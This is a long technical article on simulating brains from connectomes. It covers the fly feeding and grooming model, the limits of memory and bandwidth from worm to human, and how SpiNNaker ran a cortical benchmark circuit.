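The first spike raises the voltage by only 4.3 mV, although its weight is 27.5 mV, because the input fades four times faster than the voltage responds. A single contact therefore moves the voltage by about 0.04 mV at most, and one spike alone can trigger another only through a connection of at least 162 contacts. If an inhibitory neuron with 40 contacts had fired at the same time as the second spike, g would have risen only to 20.2 mV, and the voltage would have peaked at 6.2 mV, below threshold.

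The value 0.275 mV is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made a motor neuron, MN9, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model's most basic result, that sugar makes the fly extend its proboscis, therefore follows partly from this choice. The wiring still matters, since MN9 responded in only one of 100 runs when the team randomly shuffled the weights.

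"One free parameter" also understates how many choices went into the model. Raising or lowering that parameter by 30% reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, from 91% to 88% or 85%. But when Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. Treating glutamate as inhibitory was reasonable given earlier experiments, but the results depend more on that choice than on the tuned parameter.

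### Feeding and grooming

In each experiment, the team makes chosen sensory neurons spike at random times but at a set average rate, and records which other neurons respond. No neuron in the model fires without input, so most of the brain stays silent. Sugar-sensing neurons activate 45 neurons when they fire 10 times per second and 455, less than 0.4% of the total, when they fire 200 times per second. Each simulated second took about five minutes on one processor thread.

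Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight activated MN9 when stimulated alone. Five of the ten are necessary for the behavior in living flies, but only three of those five substantially reduced MN9's activity when silenced in the model.

For a broader test, Shiu and colleagues engineered flies so that red light switched on one type of neuron at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. They tested 106 types in the fly's feeding region, using ten flies for each. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would lift the proboscis, and ten did. Of the other 95, four also did.

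The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, inhibits feeding, though too weakly to overcome a strong sugar signal. Researchers had suspected that these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. Experiments on living flies matched the prediction. Switching on the Ir94e neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but not to strong, whereas switching on the bitter neurons stopped them in both cases. This result is more impressive than recovering a known circuit because it contradicted what researchers expected.

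The model predicted that silencing certain neurons would make flies less willing to drink water. The team silenced six of these neurons in living flies, and five had the predicted effect. The team also silenced five neurons that the model predicted would make no difference, and four made none.

Grooming provided a more independent check, since the team had tuned the model on feeding. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there detect a disturbance. Stimulating 147 of these neurons in the model activated the four types of neuron that earlier work had placed in the grooming circuit. Two groups of the touch neurons connect directly to the same cell in that circuit, with 103 and 78 contacts, so judging by the wiring diagram alone, both should activate it. In the model, only the first group activated it strongly, and recordings from living flies showed the same result. The model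 suggests that three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but nobody had tested this explanation when the paper appeared.

The model's wrong predictions are also useful, because they point to what it leaves out. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, but not in the model. Phantom is inhibitory, and probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. In the model that neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model also underestimated the role of a neuron called Usnea. When the team blocked Usnea's ability to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if the neuron had been silenced, which suggests that it acts through chemical signals that the model doesn't include.

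### What the 95% counts

Publicity for the model gives its accuracy as 95%, but Shiu and colleagues report 91% for the 164 predictions they could check against experiments. The higher figure probably comes from the test of 106 types, in which the model was right about 101, or 95%.

That test is easier than it sounds, because only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis. A model that always answered "no" would have been right about the other 92, or 87%. The model found ten of the 14 with only one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall accuracy on the test. Excluding this test, its accuracy was 84%, which is probably the best single figure for how well it does on these circuits but gives little evidence about the rest of the brain. Nearly all the predictions concern whether a neuron responds or matters for a behavior, and Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's firing rates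 are unlikely to be accurate.

### Training the unknown numbers

A modeller can keep the wiring fixed and have a computer search for the missing numbers, instead of giving every contact the same strength. Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues did this in the 50 models of the fly's visual system described earlier. The program starts with a guess, runs the model on a film, and measures how badly it detects motion. It then calculates how a small change in each unknown number would affect the error, adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Modern AI systems learn in much the same way, except that here the connectome determines which neurons may connect.

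Shiu and colleagues count 734 free parameters in this model, against one in their Berkeley model. The extra parameters let different types of neuron behave differently, which they can't do in the Berkeley model. The Transmitter reports that the trained models correctly identified the fly's known motion detectors, called T4 and T5, and that other neurons also seemed to compute motion. Jakob Macke, who co-led the work, says only experiments can settle whether those other neurons do so in real flies.

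Training has drawbacks besides needing a well-understood task. Many parameter settings may work equally well for the task, which is one reason to train 50 models instead of one. Abrupt events such as the reset after a spike also make it harder to calculate how a small parameter change affects the error. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory says that, in his experience, models that follow the connectome more faithfully are harder to train to match an animal's behavior. His model of fly vision started from recordings of courting males in which he had silenced particular neurons. The female connectome later confirmed some of its predictions.

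The approach has begun to spread beyond vision. John Tuthill's group at the University of Washington used a similar one to identify a circuit that seems to control walking. In April 2025 Turaga's group published a simulated fly body that walks and flies, though its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network that isn't based on a connectome. New simulators also let modellers train biologically detailed Hodgkin–Huxley neurons in this way.

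### Building each cell in detail

The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram started in 2005 at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, took the most detailed approach. Its best-known result, published in 2015, was a model of a small block of rat cortex with about 31,000 multi-compartment neurons. The team had no connectome for the block, so they placed digital copies of reconstructed neurons in it and worked out the connections from where the branches came close, using rules based on the available measurements.

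Researchers can use detailed models to answer questions that they can't answer with point neurons. They can remove one type of ion channel and see what happens to the circuit, or calculate the electric field that an electrode in the tissue would pick up, which depends on the shape and position of each cell. *CoreNEURON*, a paper on software for running detailed models, cites work that used such models to reinterpret these electrode signals.

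The parameter values for these models are hard to find. Modellers once adjusted channel densities by hand until the simulated spikes looked right. Programs now generate many candidate settings, keep those that best match recordings from real cells, and vary them again. But, as with the synapses in BAAIWorm, quite different settings can fit equally well. Most of the recordings come from slices of mammalian brain, and nobody has comparable recordings for every neuron in a fly.

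### How much detail is enough

In *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, even Blue Brain researchers Cremonesi and Schürmann (2020) call choosing the right level of detail "a formidable challenge". Thomas Clandinin, who made some of the recordings of fly vision described earlier, told The Transmitter that connectome-based simulations can give a "sketch" of what a brain region does, but that some papers read too much into single neurons. Adriane Otopalik of Janelia objects that these simulations don't learn. She thinks connections that change with experience are what make a brain a brain, and it seems odd to her to design a model without them.

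Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers will have to find out by experiment which details a model needs. They propose doing this by collecting wiring, molecular data and recordings from the same individual worms, fish and flies before anyone spends heavily on a mammal.

Shiu and colleagues trace the fly model's clearest failures to missing background activity and missing neuromodulators. Adding ion channels or dendrites to every cell would not by itself fix either problem. These early results suggest that, for predicting which neurons take part in a simple behavior, modellers would probably gain more from adding background activity and neuromodulators than from using a more detailed neuron model. That may not hold for flight or song, which depend more on spike timing, because the feeding and grooming tests hardly measured timing.

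## Counting the synapses: why memory and traffic set the limit

Once a modeller has the wiring and the equations, four numbers give a first estimate of the computer that the model will need. They are the number of neurons, N; the average number of connections per neuron, k; the number of bytes that the machine stores for each connection, b; and the average firing rate, f, in spikes per second, or hertz (Hz). Then

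memory for connections = N × k × b,

deliveries per second = N × k × f.

A delivery adds one spike's effect to one receiving neuron. The second formula gives the number of deliveries per second of model time, so a machine running in real time must complete that many in each second of actual time. The work of updating the neurons grows only with N. With steps of 0.1 ms, each neuron needs 10,000 updates per second, however many connections it has.

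Connections take more memory than neurons even when each neuron has relatively few of them. *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) gives figures for NEST, a widely used simulator for CPU clusters. A simple neuron takes about 1,100 bytes and the simplest connection takes 16, so connections need more memory than neurons once there are more than about 69 per neuron. The fly, with a little over 100 per neuron, is just beyond that point. For a cortical neuron with 10,000 connections, the connections take about 145 times as much memory as the neuron itself.

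The crossover comes later in computing time. Deliveries become as numerous as neuron updates when k × f reaches 10,000, for example with 2,500 connections per neuron at 4 Hz. The cortical circuit described earlier, with nearly 4,000 connections per neuron and about three spikes per second, is slightly past that point. A delivery also tends to take longer than an update. Kunkel and colleagues say that a neuron update takes about ten arithmetic operations and that most of the operations in their simulations go to fetching scattered data for deliveries. For a similar network of simple neurons, *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* predicts that deliveries take over 60% of the running time.

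The Berkeley fly model is far below this crossover. Its 127,400 neurons need about 1.3 billion updates per simulated second. Even if all 455 neurons that respond to strong sugar fired 100 times in that second, they would cause only about five million deliveries, assuming an average fan-out. Synapses take up most of the memory, but nearly all the arithmetic goes into updating silent neurons.

### From worm to human

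The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that anatomists have imaged contains about 523 million synapses. At that density, the whole brain's 420 to 460 cubic millimetres would hold roughly 230 billion. That is a rough guess, since nobody has counted the synapses in a whole mouse brain, and about 52 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, which is wired very differently from cortex. For the human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses. The best estimate, about 164 trillion, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

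| Brain | Links to store | At 1 byte | At 4 bytes | At 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 6,700 contacts | 6.7 kilobytes | 27 kilobytes | 107 kilobytes |
| Adult fly | 15 million connections | 15 megabytes | 60 megabytes | 240 megabytes |
| Mouse | 230 billion contacts | 230 gigabytes | 920 gigabytes | 3.7 terabytes |
| Human | 100–1,000 trillion contacts | 0.1–1 petabyte | 0.4–4 petabytes | 1.6–16 petabytes |

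The mouse and human rows give the number of contacts, because nobody knows how many connections those contacts would merge into. The rows therefore probably overstate the memory a merged model would need.

A single byte can hold a weight with 256 possible values, but nothing else. Wang and colleagues' estimate of about a petabyte for a human brain covers only the weights. The machine also has to store which neuron each connection reaches. Identifying one of the fly's 139,255 neurons takes 18 bits, or a little over two bytes, and identifying one of 86 billion human neurons takes 37 bits. Four bytes can hold a weight and a short address that is valid only within one core. NEST uses 16 bytes for a fixed connection, including its delay and type.

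On these figures, the fly's connections would fit in the memory of a cheap phone. The mouse's connections need 0.9 terabytes at four bytes each, or 1.8 terabytes at eight. One leading GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four to seven of them could hold the mouse's connections. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise expect a mouse model to need a fairly small GPU cluster. El Capitan, a supercomputer with about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, could hold the human connections at four bytes each. At 16 bytes each, they would fit only if the true number of synapses is in the lower part of the range.

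### Updating every synapse, or waiting for a spike

A simulator can update every connection at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. In a network with a billion connections and steps of 0.1 ms, this takes 10 trillion updates per second of model time. An event-driven simulator updates a connection only when a spike arrives. If the neurons fire at 1 Hz on average, it makes a billion updates per second of model time, 10,000 times fewer. At 40 Hz it makes 40 billion, which is still 250 times fewer.

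The real saving is smaller because a processor can run through all the connections in order much faster than it can jump between scattered ones. If one delivery takes as long as 50 sequential updates, the saving falls from a factor of 10,000 to 200 at 1 Hz and from 250 to 5 at 40 Hz, and it vanishes at 200 Hz. In general, it vanishes when the firing rate times this ratio (here 50) reaches the number of steps per second.

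Average rates in real brains are well below that. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an average of 4 Hz for rodent cortex, and human recordings often average between 0.5 and 4 Hz. In the earlier Apple GPU test, skipping inactive entries didn't help, but about 10% of the entries were active at each step. At 0.1 ms steps, that would be equivalent to neurons firing 1,000 times per second. The test is therefore weaker evidence against event-driven computing for brains than it first appears, although a GPU's cost ratio may also be much higher than 50.

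Most of the worm's neurons seem not to spike, and gap junctions pass current all the time, so a program has to recalculate both at every step instead of waiting for events such as spikes. This adds little work for the worm, because its 6,700 contacts would need only 67 million updates per second. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons also change continuously, but a simulator can update the neurons at every step and the synapses only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this mixed approach would cut the computation by several orders of magnitude in all the animals they considered. They warn that in large, densely connected networks with a lot of activity, keeping track of the events could cancel the gain.

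### Four different limits

A model can run out of four things, and claims about "memory" often mix them up.

Total memory determines whether the model can be loaded at all. This is the limit that the table estimates.

The memory beside each core can run out long before the chip's total does. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had room for a million neurons and 256 million synapses, far more than the fly brain needs. But each neuron could have only 256 inputs, and the fly's best-connected neuron has 10,356. Wang and colleagues explain that total memory is a poor guide to what will fit on Loihi 2 and other chips that spread memory among the cores, because each core can use only its own small share. A few neurons with very many inputs can fill some cores while others remain half empty.

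Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a processor can read from and write to memory. Ordinary processors fetch memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes, so changing a four-byte number may move sixteen times as much data as necessary. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* estimates that a server processor with 18 cores could run about 10,000 simple cortical neurons in real time before reaching this limit. A mouse brain has 7,000 times as many neurons. At four bytes per connection, a few large servers could hold the whole brain in memory, but running it in real time would take thousands of these 18-core processors, even allowing for the mouse having fewer synapses per neuron.

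Messages between chips are the fourth limit. Both their volume and the time spent waiting for them can slow a simulation, and for brain models the waiting is often worse. A spike can't affect its target until the connection's delay has passed, so chips can save up their spikes and exchange them once per shortest delay. In the fly model, where the delay is 1.8 ms, this requires at least 556 exchanges per second of model time. Every exchange takes some minimum time, or latency, even if it carries no spikes. Splitting the same model across a bigger machine gives each core less to compute but doesn't reduce the number of exchanges.

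### Which limit came first

In 2014 the limit was total memory. Kunkel and colleagues filled the K computer in Japan, then one of the largest in the world, with a network of 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. They wired it at random because the aim was to test the software. The network took 1.07 petabytes, or about 96 bytes per synapse. Each synapse itself needed only 16 or 24 bytes, and most of the rest went on tables for finding the synapses. They write that memory for synapses, not computation, limited how many neurons each core could take. In their tests on JUQUEEN, a German supercomputer, they used only 8 of the 64 threads available on each node.

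The tables grew so large because a neuron's targets were scattered over so many cores. If a neuron has 10,000 targets spread at random over 640,000 cores, the chance that a given core has none of them is about e^(−10,000/640,000), or 98.4%. A core that has any has exactly one in about 99% of cases. Earlier versions of NEST kept a list for every sender with a target on the core, and each list took 136 bytes on top of the 48 for the connection. The new version used a much smaller structure for lists of one. It also ran faster on the same networks, which Kunkel and colleagues take as a sign that memory access had been taking up much of the time.

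Even so, one second of model time took 41 minutes. NEST sent every spike to every node, where each core checked whether it held any of the spike's targets. At the network's average firing rate of 4.5 Hz, each core had to check about 8.4 billion spikes per simulated second, and fewer than 1% of them had a target there. *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* describes a later redesign in which each neuron stores the locations of its targets, so its spikes go only to the cores that need them. This sends fewer messages but uses extra memory for every target.

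Five years later, *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* used a mathematical model of the hardware to predict which limit would come next. All three kinds of brain model it considered would gain most from more memory bandwidth on a small cluster and from lower latency between machines on a very large one, and the volume of messages was never the limit. The paper also estimated that a network of simple neurons would run about 34 times faster if its data fitted into the fastest memory inside the processor rather than main memory. Detailed neurons, which need more arithmetic, would run only 2.4 times faster. These predictions are for one Intel processor and leave out learning, but they give a useful estimate of the speedup from placing memory beside the cores.

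Zanichelli and colleagues, by contrast, name memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which data can pass between chips) as the two main hardware limits for mammalian models. They cite Kunkel and colleagues in support, but that study is mainly about memory. The disagreement partly reflects differences in what the chips exchange. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the traffic partly to simulations that update every neuron and synapse at every step, whereas NEST sends only spikes. A mouse brain firing at 4 Hz produces 280 million spikes per second. At four bytes each, that is 1.1 gigabytes per second, and a single link of the K computer could carry five. A human brain at 1 Hz, with five-byte addresses, would produce about 430 gigabytes per second. Such a link could not carry all of that to every node, so volume would matter too at that size unless each spike went only to the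 nodes that needed it.

Measurements since then mostly support the emphasis on memory access. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) reports that an established simulator ran in up to 50% less time after programmers rearranged the code so that the processor requested data before it needed them. The model and the hardware stayed the same, so the processor had been spending much of its time waiting for data. The fast Graphcore run of the cortical circuit, described earlier, also supports this emphasis.

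Ordinary clusters can still hold large models if speed doesn't matter. *Scaling of a Large-Scale Simulation of Synchronous Slow-Wave and Asynchronous Awake-Like Activity* describes a model of a square centimetre of cortex with 27 billion synapses. The model used 837 gigabytes of memory, or 31 bytes per synapse, and ran about 30 times slower than real time on 1,024 cores. The simulator made between 3 and 4.1 billion deliveries per second. If it used all 1,024 cores to reach those speeds, each core spent roughly a quarter to a third of a microsecond per delivery, which is enough time for hundreds of arithmetic operations.

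### Processors have outgrown memory

Faster processors alone will not remove this limit. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak operations per second have grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that compounds to about 243-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold, a gap engineers call the memory wall.

The amount of memory has lagged as well. In 2004 Japan's Earth Simulator could perform 41 trillion operations per second and had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory, so it has nearly 80 times less memory for each operation per second. This is less of a problem for programs that do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch. But delivering a spike takes only one addition per fetch, so brain models gain much less from new processors than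 the headline speeds suggest.

### What learning adds

Plasticity makes each connection take more memory and each spike more work to process. In NEST, a connection with STDP, the spike-timing rule described earlier, takes 24 bytes instead of 16 because it keeps a record of recent spikes. At that size, the mouse brain would need about 5.5 terabytes and the human brain between 2.4 and 24 petabytes, not counting any tables.

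Writing the changed weights back adds to the memory traffic. STDP also depends on the receiving neuron's spikes, but simulators usually store connections by sender, so finding all the connections into one neuron means searching the whole table or keeping a second index. Simulators commonly avoid this search by storing each neuron's recent spike times and updating a connection only when its sender next fires, but each delivery then requires more arithmetic and more data.

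Learning also limits how few bits a modeller can use for each weight. If a weight has only 256 possible values, a change smaller than one step disappears when the machine rounds it, so even a thousand such changes may leave the weight unchanged. Models that grow new connections also need spare memory to store them and a quick way to find them.

Most published estimates leave out long-term plasticity, so a claim that some machine could run a mouse or human brain usually refers to a brain that can't learn. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* omits it, and so do both scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues use for their hardware estimates. They acknowledge that the resulting models could not form new memories.

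### Making synapses smaller

The simplest way to save memory is to use fewer bits. Kunkel and colleagues cut NEST's connections from 48 bytes to 16 without rounding the weights. They replaced the target's eight-byte address with a two-byte number, enough for 65,536 neurons per core, and packed the delay and type into four bytes. Shrinking the eight-byte weight could have saved up to seven more bytes, but would have lost precision. Weights in the fly model range from −2,405 to 1,897 contacts, although most are below 100 in size. One byte would store most of them exactly but limit the strongest to about 127.

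Merging contacts into connections cuts the number of links to store for the fly brain by about 70%. The Berkeley model loses nothing by this, because all its contacts have the same strength and delay and its neurons have no shape. A multi-compartment model would lose the position of each contact on the dendrites. If contacts can weaken with use or strengthen separately, merging also loses those individual changes.

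Some networks need almost no storage for their wiring. If the modeller generates connections at random according to a rule, the machine can store just the rule and a seed, the number that starts its random number generator. Whenever a neuron spikes, the machine reruns the generator from the same seed, gets the same targets and weights, and then discards them. This replaces memory with arithmetic, which is fast relative to memory access (the memory wall). But the method can't reproduce a measured connectome, because no known rule generates one exactly, and the machine must still store any changes made by learning.

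A less extreme version exploits repeating structure. Kunkel and colleagues compare their record with an earlier simulation of 1.62 billion neurons, each with about 5,700 synapses. The earlier simulation needed less than 0.144 petabytes, or about 16 bytes per synapse, because its wiring followed a modular plan. Their own network was about 20% larger but took more than seven times the memory, since its software could handle any wiring. Simulating a real brain from a scan would also require software that can handle any wiring, so records set with regular wiring are a poor guide to the memory a connectome would take.

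Hardware can also store a weight as a physical quantity, such as how easily a tiny device conducts electricity. A voltage applied to the device produces a current in proportion to the weight, and a wire shared by many devices adds up their currents. The multiplication and addition happen where the weights are stored, so the weights don't have to be fetched. Spikey, an analogue chip that *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* mentions, runs its small networks about 1,000 times faster than real time. Analogue hardware is less accurate, though, because no two devices are quite alike and their values can drift. The devices are often laid out in a grid with a place for every possible connection, which suits dense networks. A single grid for the fly brain would need 19 billion places for 15 million connections, leaving more than 99.9% empty. Dividing it into smaller grids would leave fewer places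 empty, but only to the extent that the connections form dense clusters.

### Is hardware the real bottleneck?

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, argues that "the main barrier to better brain emulation models is not hardware or algorithms" but a shortage of good experimental data. It points out that nobody has recorded the whole brain of any animal at the level of single cells. The full report's hardware chapter, however, warns about memory and interconnects. Whether those warnings contradict the summary depends on the size of the brain being simulated.

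The summary is right about worms and flies. A brain with a million neurons and 1,000 connections per neuron would need 16 gigabytes at 16 bytes per connection, which fits on a desktop graphics card. The summary estimates that a project to emulate a brain of up to that size would cost a few hundred million dollars and could succeed within a decade, with the computer a small part of the cost. Better hardware can still make these models more useful. Simulating one day of a fly's life would take 300 days at the Berkeley fly model's original speed. Fitting unknown values to recordings can require thousands of runs, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave that computation out of their estimates because they found no reliable figures for it.

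Missing data is still the main problem in simulating a mouse brain. A few GPUs could store the connections of a simple model, but nobody has a mouse connectome, and according to the full report, there is no foreseeable way to record all 70 million neurons at once. Hardware would become a serious constraint if the model had to learn, use detailed neurons or run in real time.

Neither the data nor a practical machine exists for simulating the human brain. A model with simple neurons and fixed synaptic weights might just fit on the largest supercomputers, but adding plasticity alone could push it beyond El Capitan's memory. The model might need still more memory if better data showed that synapses need more than a single weight.

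## Building the machine: SpiNNaker and the cortical circuit it was tested on

SpiNNaker, the million-core machine at Manchester, connects ordinary programmable processors through an unusual network. Since 2018 its designers and their competitors have run the same model of a small patch of cortex, so SpiNNaker is easier to compare with other computers than most brain-inspired hardware is.

### From one core to a million

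SpiNNaker is built from chips that each have 18 ARM968 cores, which are simple and use little power. Each core has 32 kilobytes of fast memory for its program and 64 for its data. The cores have no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions, so programs store voltages and weights as whole numbers with a fixed position for the binary point.

The 64 kilobytes can hold the state of a core's neurons but not their connections. At four bytes each, only about 16,000 connections would fit, and two cortical neurons can together have more than that. SpiNNaker therefore stores the connections in a separate 128-megabyte memory shared by all the cores on a chip. A core fetches them through a direct memory access (DMA) controller, a circuit that copies blocks of data without occupying the core. This design only partly follows the principle of keeping memory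 beside the processor, because the synapses are stored one step away from the core.

Each chip also has a router with links to six neighbouring chips. Chips share no memory with one another and communicate only through small packets. A board has 48 chips, and the full machine has 57,600 chips, 1,036,800 cores and over 7 terabytes of shared memory, according to *Neuromorphic Sentiment Analysis Using Spiking Neural Networks*.

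The Human Brain Project, a large research programme funded by the European Union, helped create this machine. In *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) describe a large system, intended for brain-scale simulation, that was then being built at Manchester as part of the project. The project also used the cortical circuit to test the online platform through which its researchers shared models and results.

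### One spike, from sender to target

When a neuron crosses its threshold, its core sends out one packet containing a 32-bit key that identifies the neuron. In the software that Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) describe in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, six bits of the key identify one of the 64 neurons on the core, and nine bits identify that group of 64 within a larger population. The other 17 help the routers direct the packet.

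The router on the sender's chip looks up the key in a table, where the matching entry lists the links and local cores that should receive a copy. Every router along the way does the same, so routers copy the packet only where its paths divide, much as an axon branches. A neuron with targets on a thousand cores sends only one packet. Passing through a router takes about half a microsecond (half a millionth of a second), and crossing from one board to another takes 0.9 microseconds.

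When a copy reaches a core, the core puts the key in a queue. It then searches a short table for the place in shared memory where the sender's row begins. The row lists the sender's connections to the neurons that this core simulates. The DMA controller copies the row into the core's own memory, and the core works through it one connection at a time.

Van Albada and colleagues give the layout of a connection in the 2018 software:

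| Part of the connection | Bits |
|---|---|
| Weight | 16 |
| Target neuron on this core | 8 |
| Delay, in time steps | 4 |
| Type, such as excitatory or inhibitory | 2 |
| Spare | 2 |

Eight bits can distinguish only 256 neurons, but that is enough because the packet has already reached the right core. The core then adds the weight to the buffer slot for the step in which the spike should arrive.

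The four-bit delay field allows only 16 different delays, up to 1.6 ms in steps of 0.1 ms. The average excitatory delay in the cortical circuit is 1.5 ms, so many delays exceed this limit. Van Albada and colleagues had to set aside extra cores only to hold spikes and send them on later.

### When spikes go missing

On a CPU cluster, the other cores wait for an overloaded one, so the simulation slows down but loses nothing. Each SpiNNaker core follows its own timer instead of waiting for the others, and it must finish its work before the next step begins, so an overload can destroy spikes.

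Some losses happen in the network. Van Albada and colleagues found that it could carry up to six million packets per second but handled bursts badly. Their cores all started each step at the same moment and sent their spikes together, so routers dropped packets. The team gave every core a random wait at the start of each step and a minimum gap between packets. For example, a core with 100 neurons and 20,000 clock cycles per step would send at most one packet every 100 cycles, which spreads its packets over half the step and leaves the other half for processing. After these changes, no packets were lost.

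Spikes that reach a core can also go unused, because in the 2019 software a core discards any still in its queue near the end of a step. Rhodes and colleagues chose this to guarantee hard real time, which requires every step to finish on schedule, not just the simulation to keep up on average. A robot that depends on the model needs that guarantee. For a scientific simulation, van Albada and colleagues argue that lost spikes are acceptable if the network still behaves as it should, so someone has to define the correct behavior and check for it.

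### How many clock cycles a synapse gets

SpiNNaker's target of 1,000 neurons per core with 1,000 inputs each, mentioned earlier, assumed that each input fires at 10 Hz on average, as Knight and Furber (2016) explain in *Synapse-Centric Mapping of Cortical Models to the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic Architecture*. That makes

1,000 × 1,000 × 10 = 10 million deliveries per second.

A core runs at 200 million cycles per second, so at 10 million spike deliveries per second it has 20 cycles for each. With 10,000 connections per neuron, there are 100 million deliveries per second and only two cycles for each, too few to read a weight and add it to a buffer. The modeller then has to put fewer neurons on the core or run the model more slowly.

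Even the budget of 20 cycles was optimistic, because it leaves no time for the neurons themselves. Knight and Furber measured 21 cycles per delivery, down from 32 in older software, and 181 cycles for each neuron update. The number of neurons that one core can run in real time is then roughly

200 million ÷ (181 × steps per second + 21 × deliveries per neuron per second).

| Connections per neuron, all at 10 Hz | Time step | Neurons per core |
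|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 ms | About 510 |
| 10,000 | 1 ms | About 88 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 ms | About 51 |

An earlier SpiNNaker model stayed close to the intended density, with 50,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, or 1,000 synapses per neuron (Sharp, Petersen and Furber, 2014, *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex*).

The formula also leaves out the overhead of handling each spike, which turned out to matter more in cortical models. Before a core can deliver a spike to its target neurons, it must respond to the packet, search the table and fetch the row. Rhodes and colleagues report that a spike with a single target on the core takes a total of 3.55 microseconds, or 710 cycles. This overhead hardly matters if the spike reaches 200 neurons on the core. In the cortical circuit, however, only about 5% of possible pairs of neurons are connected, so a spike reaches on average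 four of a core's 80 neurons, and the core spends most of its time on overhead.

Giving the core fewer neurons makes this worse, because the core still receives nearly all the same spikes but each one leads to fewer deliveries. In Knight and Furber's tests, a core's peak rate fell from 6 million deliveries per second to 3.6 million when they reduced the share of neuron pairs that were connected from 100% to 20%.

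### The cortical circuit

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published the benchmark model in 2014. It represents the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with 77,169 LIF neurons and about 300 million synapses. Its four layers each have an excitatory and an inhibitory population.

Potjans and Diesmann used published anatomy and recordings to estimate how likely a neuron in one population is to connect to a neuron in another, and a computer then draws the individual connections at random. The model therefore has realistic average connectivity but does not copy any animal's wiring. About half of a cortical neuron's inputs come from outside the modeled patch, and the model replaces these with random spikes or a constant current.

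This circuit is the smallest piece of cortex in which both the number of connections per neuron and the chance that two neurons connect can be realistic. Neurons in larger circuits have only moderately more connections each, so van Albada and colleagues expect that a machine able to run this circuit could run larger ones if hardware were added roughly in proportion to their size.

The model is harder for SpiNNaker to run than its size suggests. SpiNNaker's designers had planned for time steps of 1 ms and 1,000 connections per neuron. The model needs steps of 0.1 ms because its synaptic currents fade with a time constant of 0.5 ms, and each of its neurons has close to 10,000 connections, counting outside inputs.

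Two correct simulations of the circuit won't produce the same spikes, because the wiring is random and small differences grow. Researchers therefore compare how fast the neurons in each population fire, how irregular the gaps between their spikes are, and how strongly the firing of pairs of neurons is correlated. Senk and colleagues point out that the correlations come out the same even if every weight is replaced by the average for its kind, so a machine can pass this test without storing the individual weights that a model of a real connectome, or one that learns, would need.

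### 2018: correct but slow

Van Albada and colleagues ran the full circuit on six SpiNNaker boards, using 217 chips and about 1,900 cores. They had to slow the machine to one twentieth of real time. They estimated that the original design allowed 20,000 cycles per ms for updating neurons and 180,000 for synapses. Shorter time steps multiplied the neuron work by ten, and denser wiring did the same to the synapse work, so each ms of the model needed two million cycles. This made the simulation ten times slower than real time, and overheads doubled the slowdown to twenty.

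Spreading the neurons over more cores would normally have helped, but the team could not put fewer than 80 on each. Using more chips creates more paths between them, and the routing tables were full. Total memory was sufficient, since at four bytes per synapse the whole circuit needs about 1.2 gigabytes, which ten chips could hold.

SpiNNaker's results were accurate even though its coarse arithmetic stored a typical excitatory weight 1 or 2% too low. Van Albada and colleagues compared them with results from a very precise version of NEST, the simulator for CPU clusters described earlier, and found differences about as large as those between two NEST runs with different random numbers.

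The energy result was less flattering. Each delivery, which most papers call a synaptic event, cost 5.9 microjoules (µJ) on SpiNNaker. NEST needed 5.8 µJ in its most economical setting, at 4.6 times slower than real time, and could run at about three times slower if it used more energy. (Senk and colleagues list 4.4 µJ for SpiNNaker, but in the original paper that is the figure for NEST without its network switch.)

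Earlier tests had found that SpiNNaker used about 0.02 µJ per delivery, nearly 300 times less, but they used steps of 1 ms and networks that kept the hardware busy. With the cortical circuit, the machine spread its work thinly over many chips and stayed on for 20 times as long, and the cooling, network switch and power supply accounted for half of the energy used. A figure for energy per synaptic event is therefore of little use without knowing which network was simulated.

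### 2019: splitting neurons from synapses

Knight and Furber had already proposed a way around the overhead. In the usual arrangement, a core simulates a group of neurons and processes all the connections into them. If the core is overloaded, the only remedy is to give it fewer neurons, which shortens every row. In their synapse-centred arrangement, one core updates a larger group of neurons, and several others on the same chip process the incoming spikes, each for a different set of senders. More synapse cores can then be added without shortening the rows. A core that handles only one type of synapse can also run simpler code, which took 15 cycles per delivery instead of 21.

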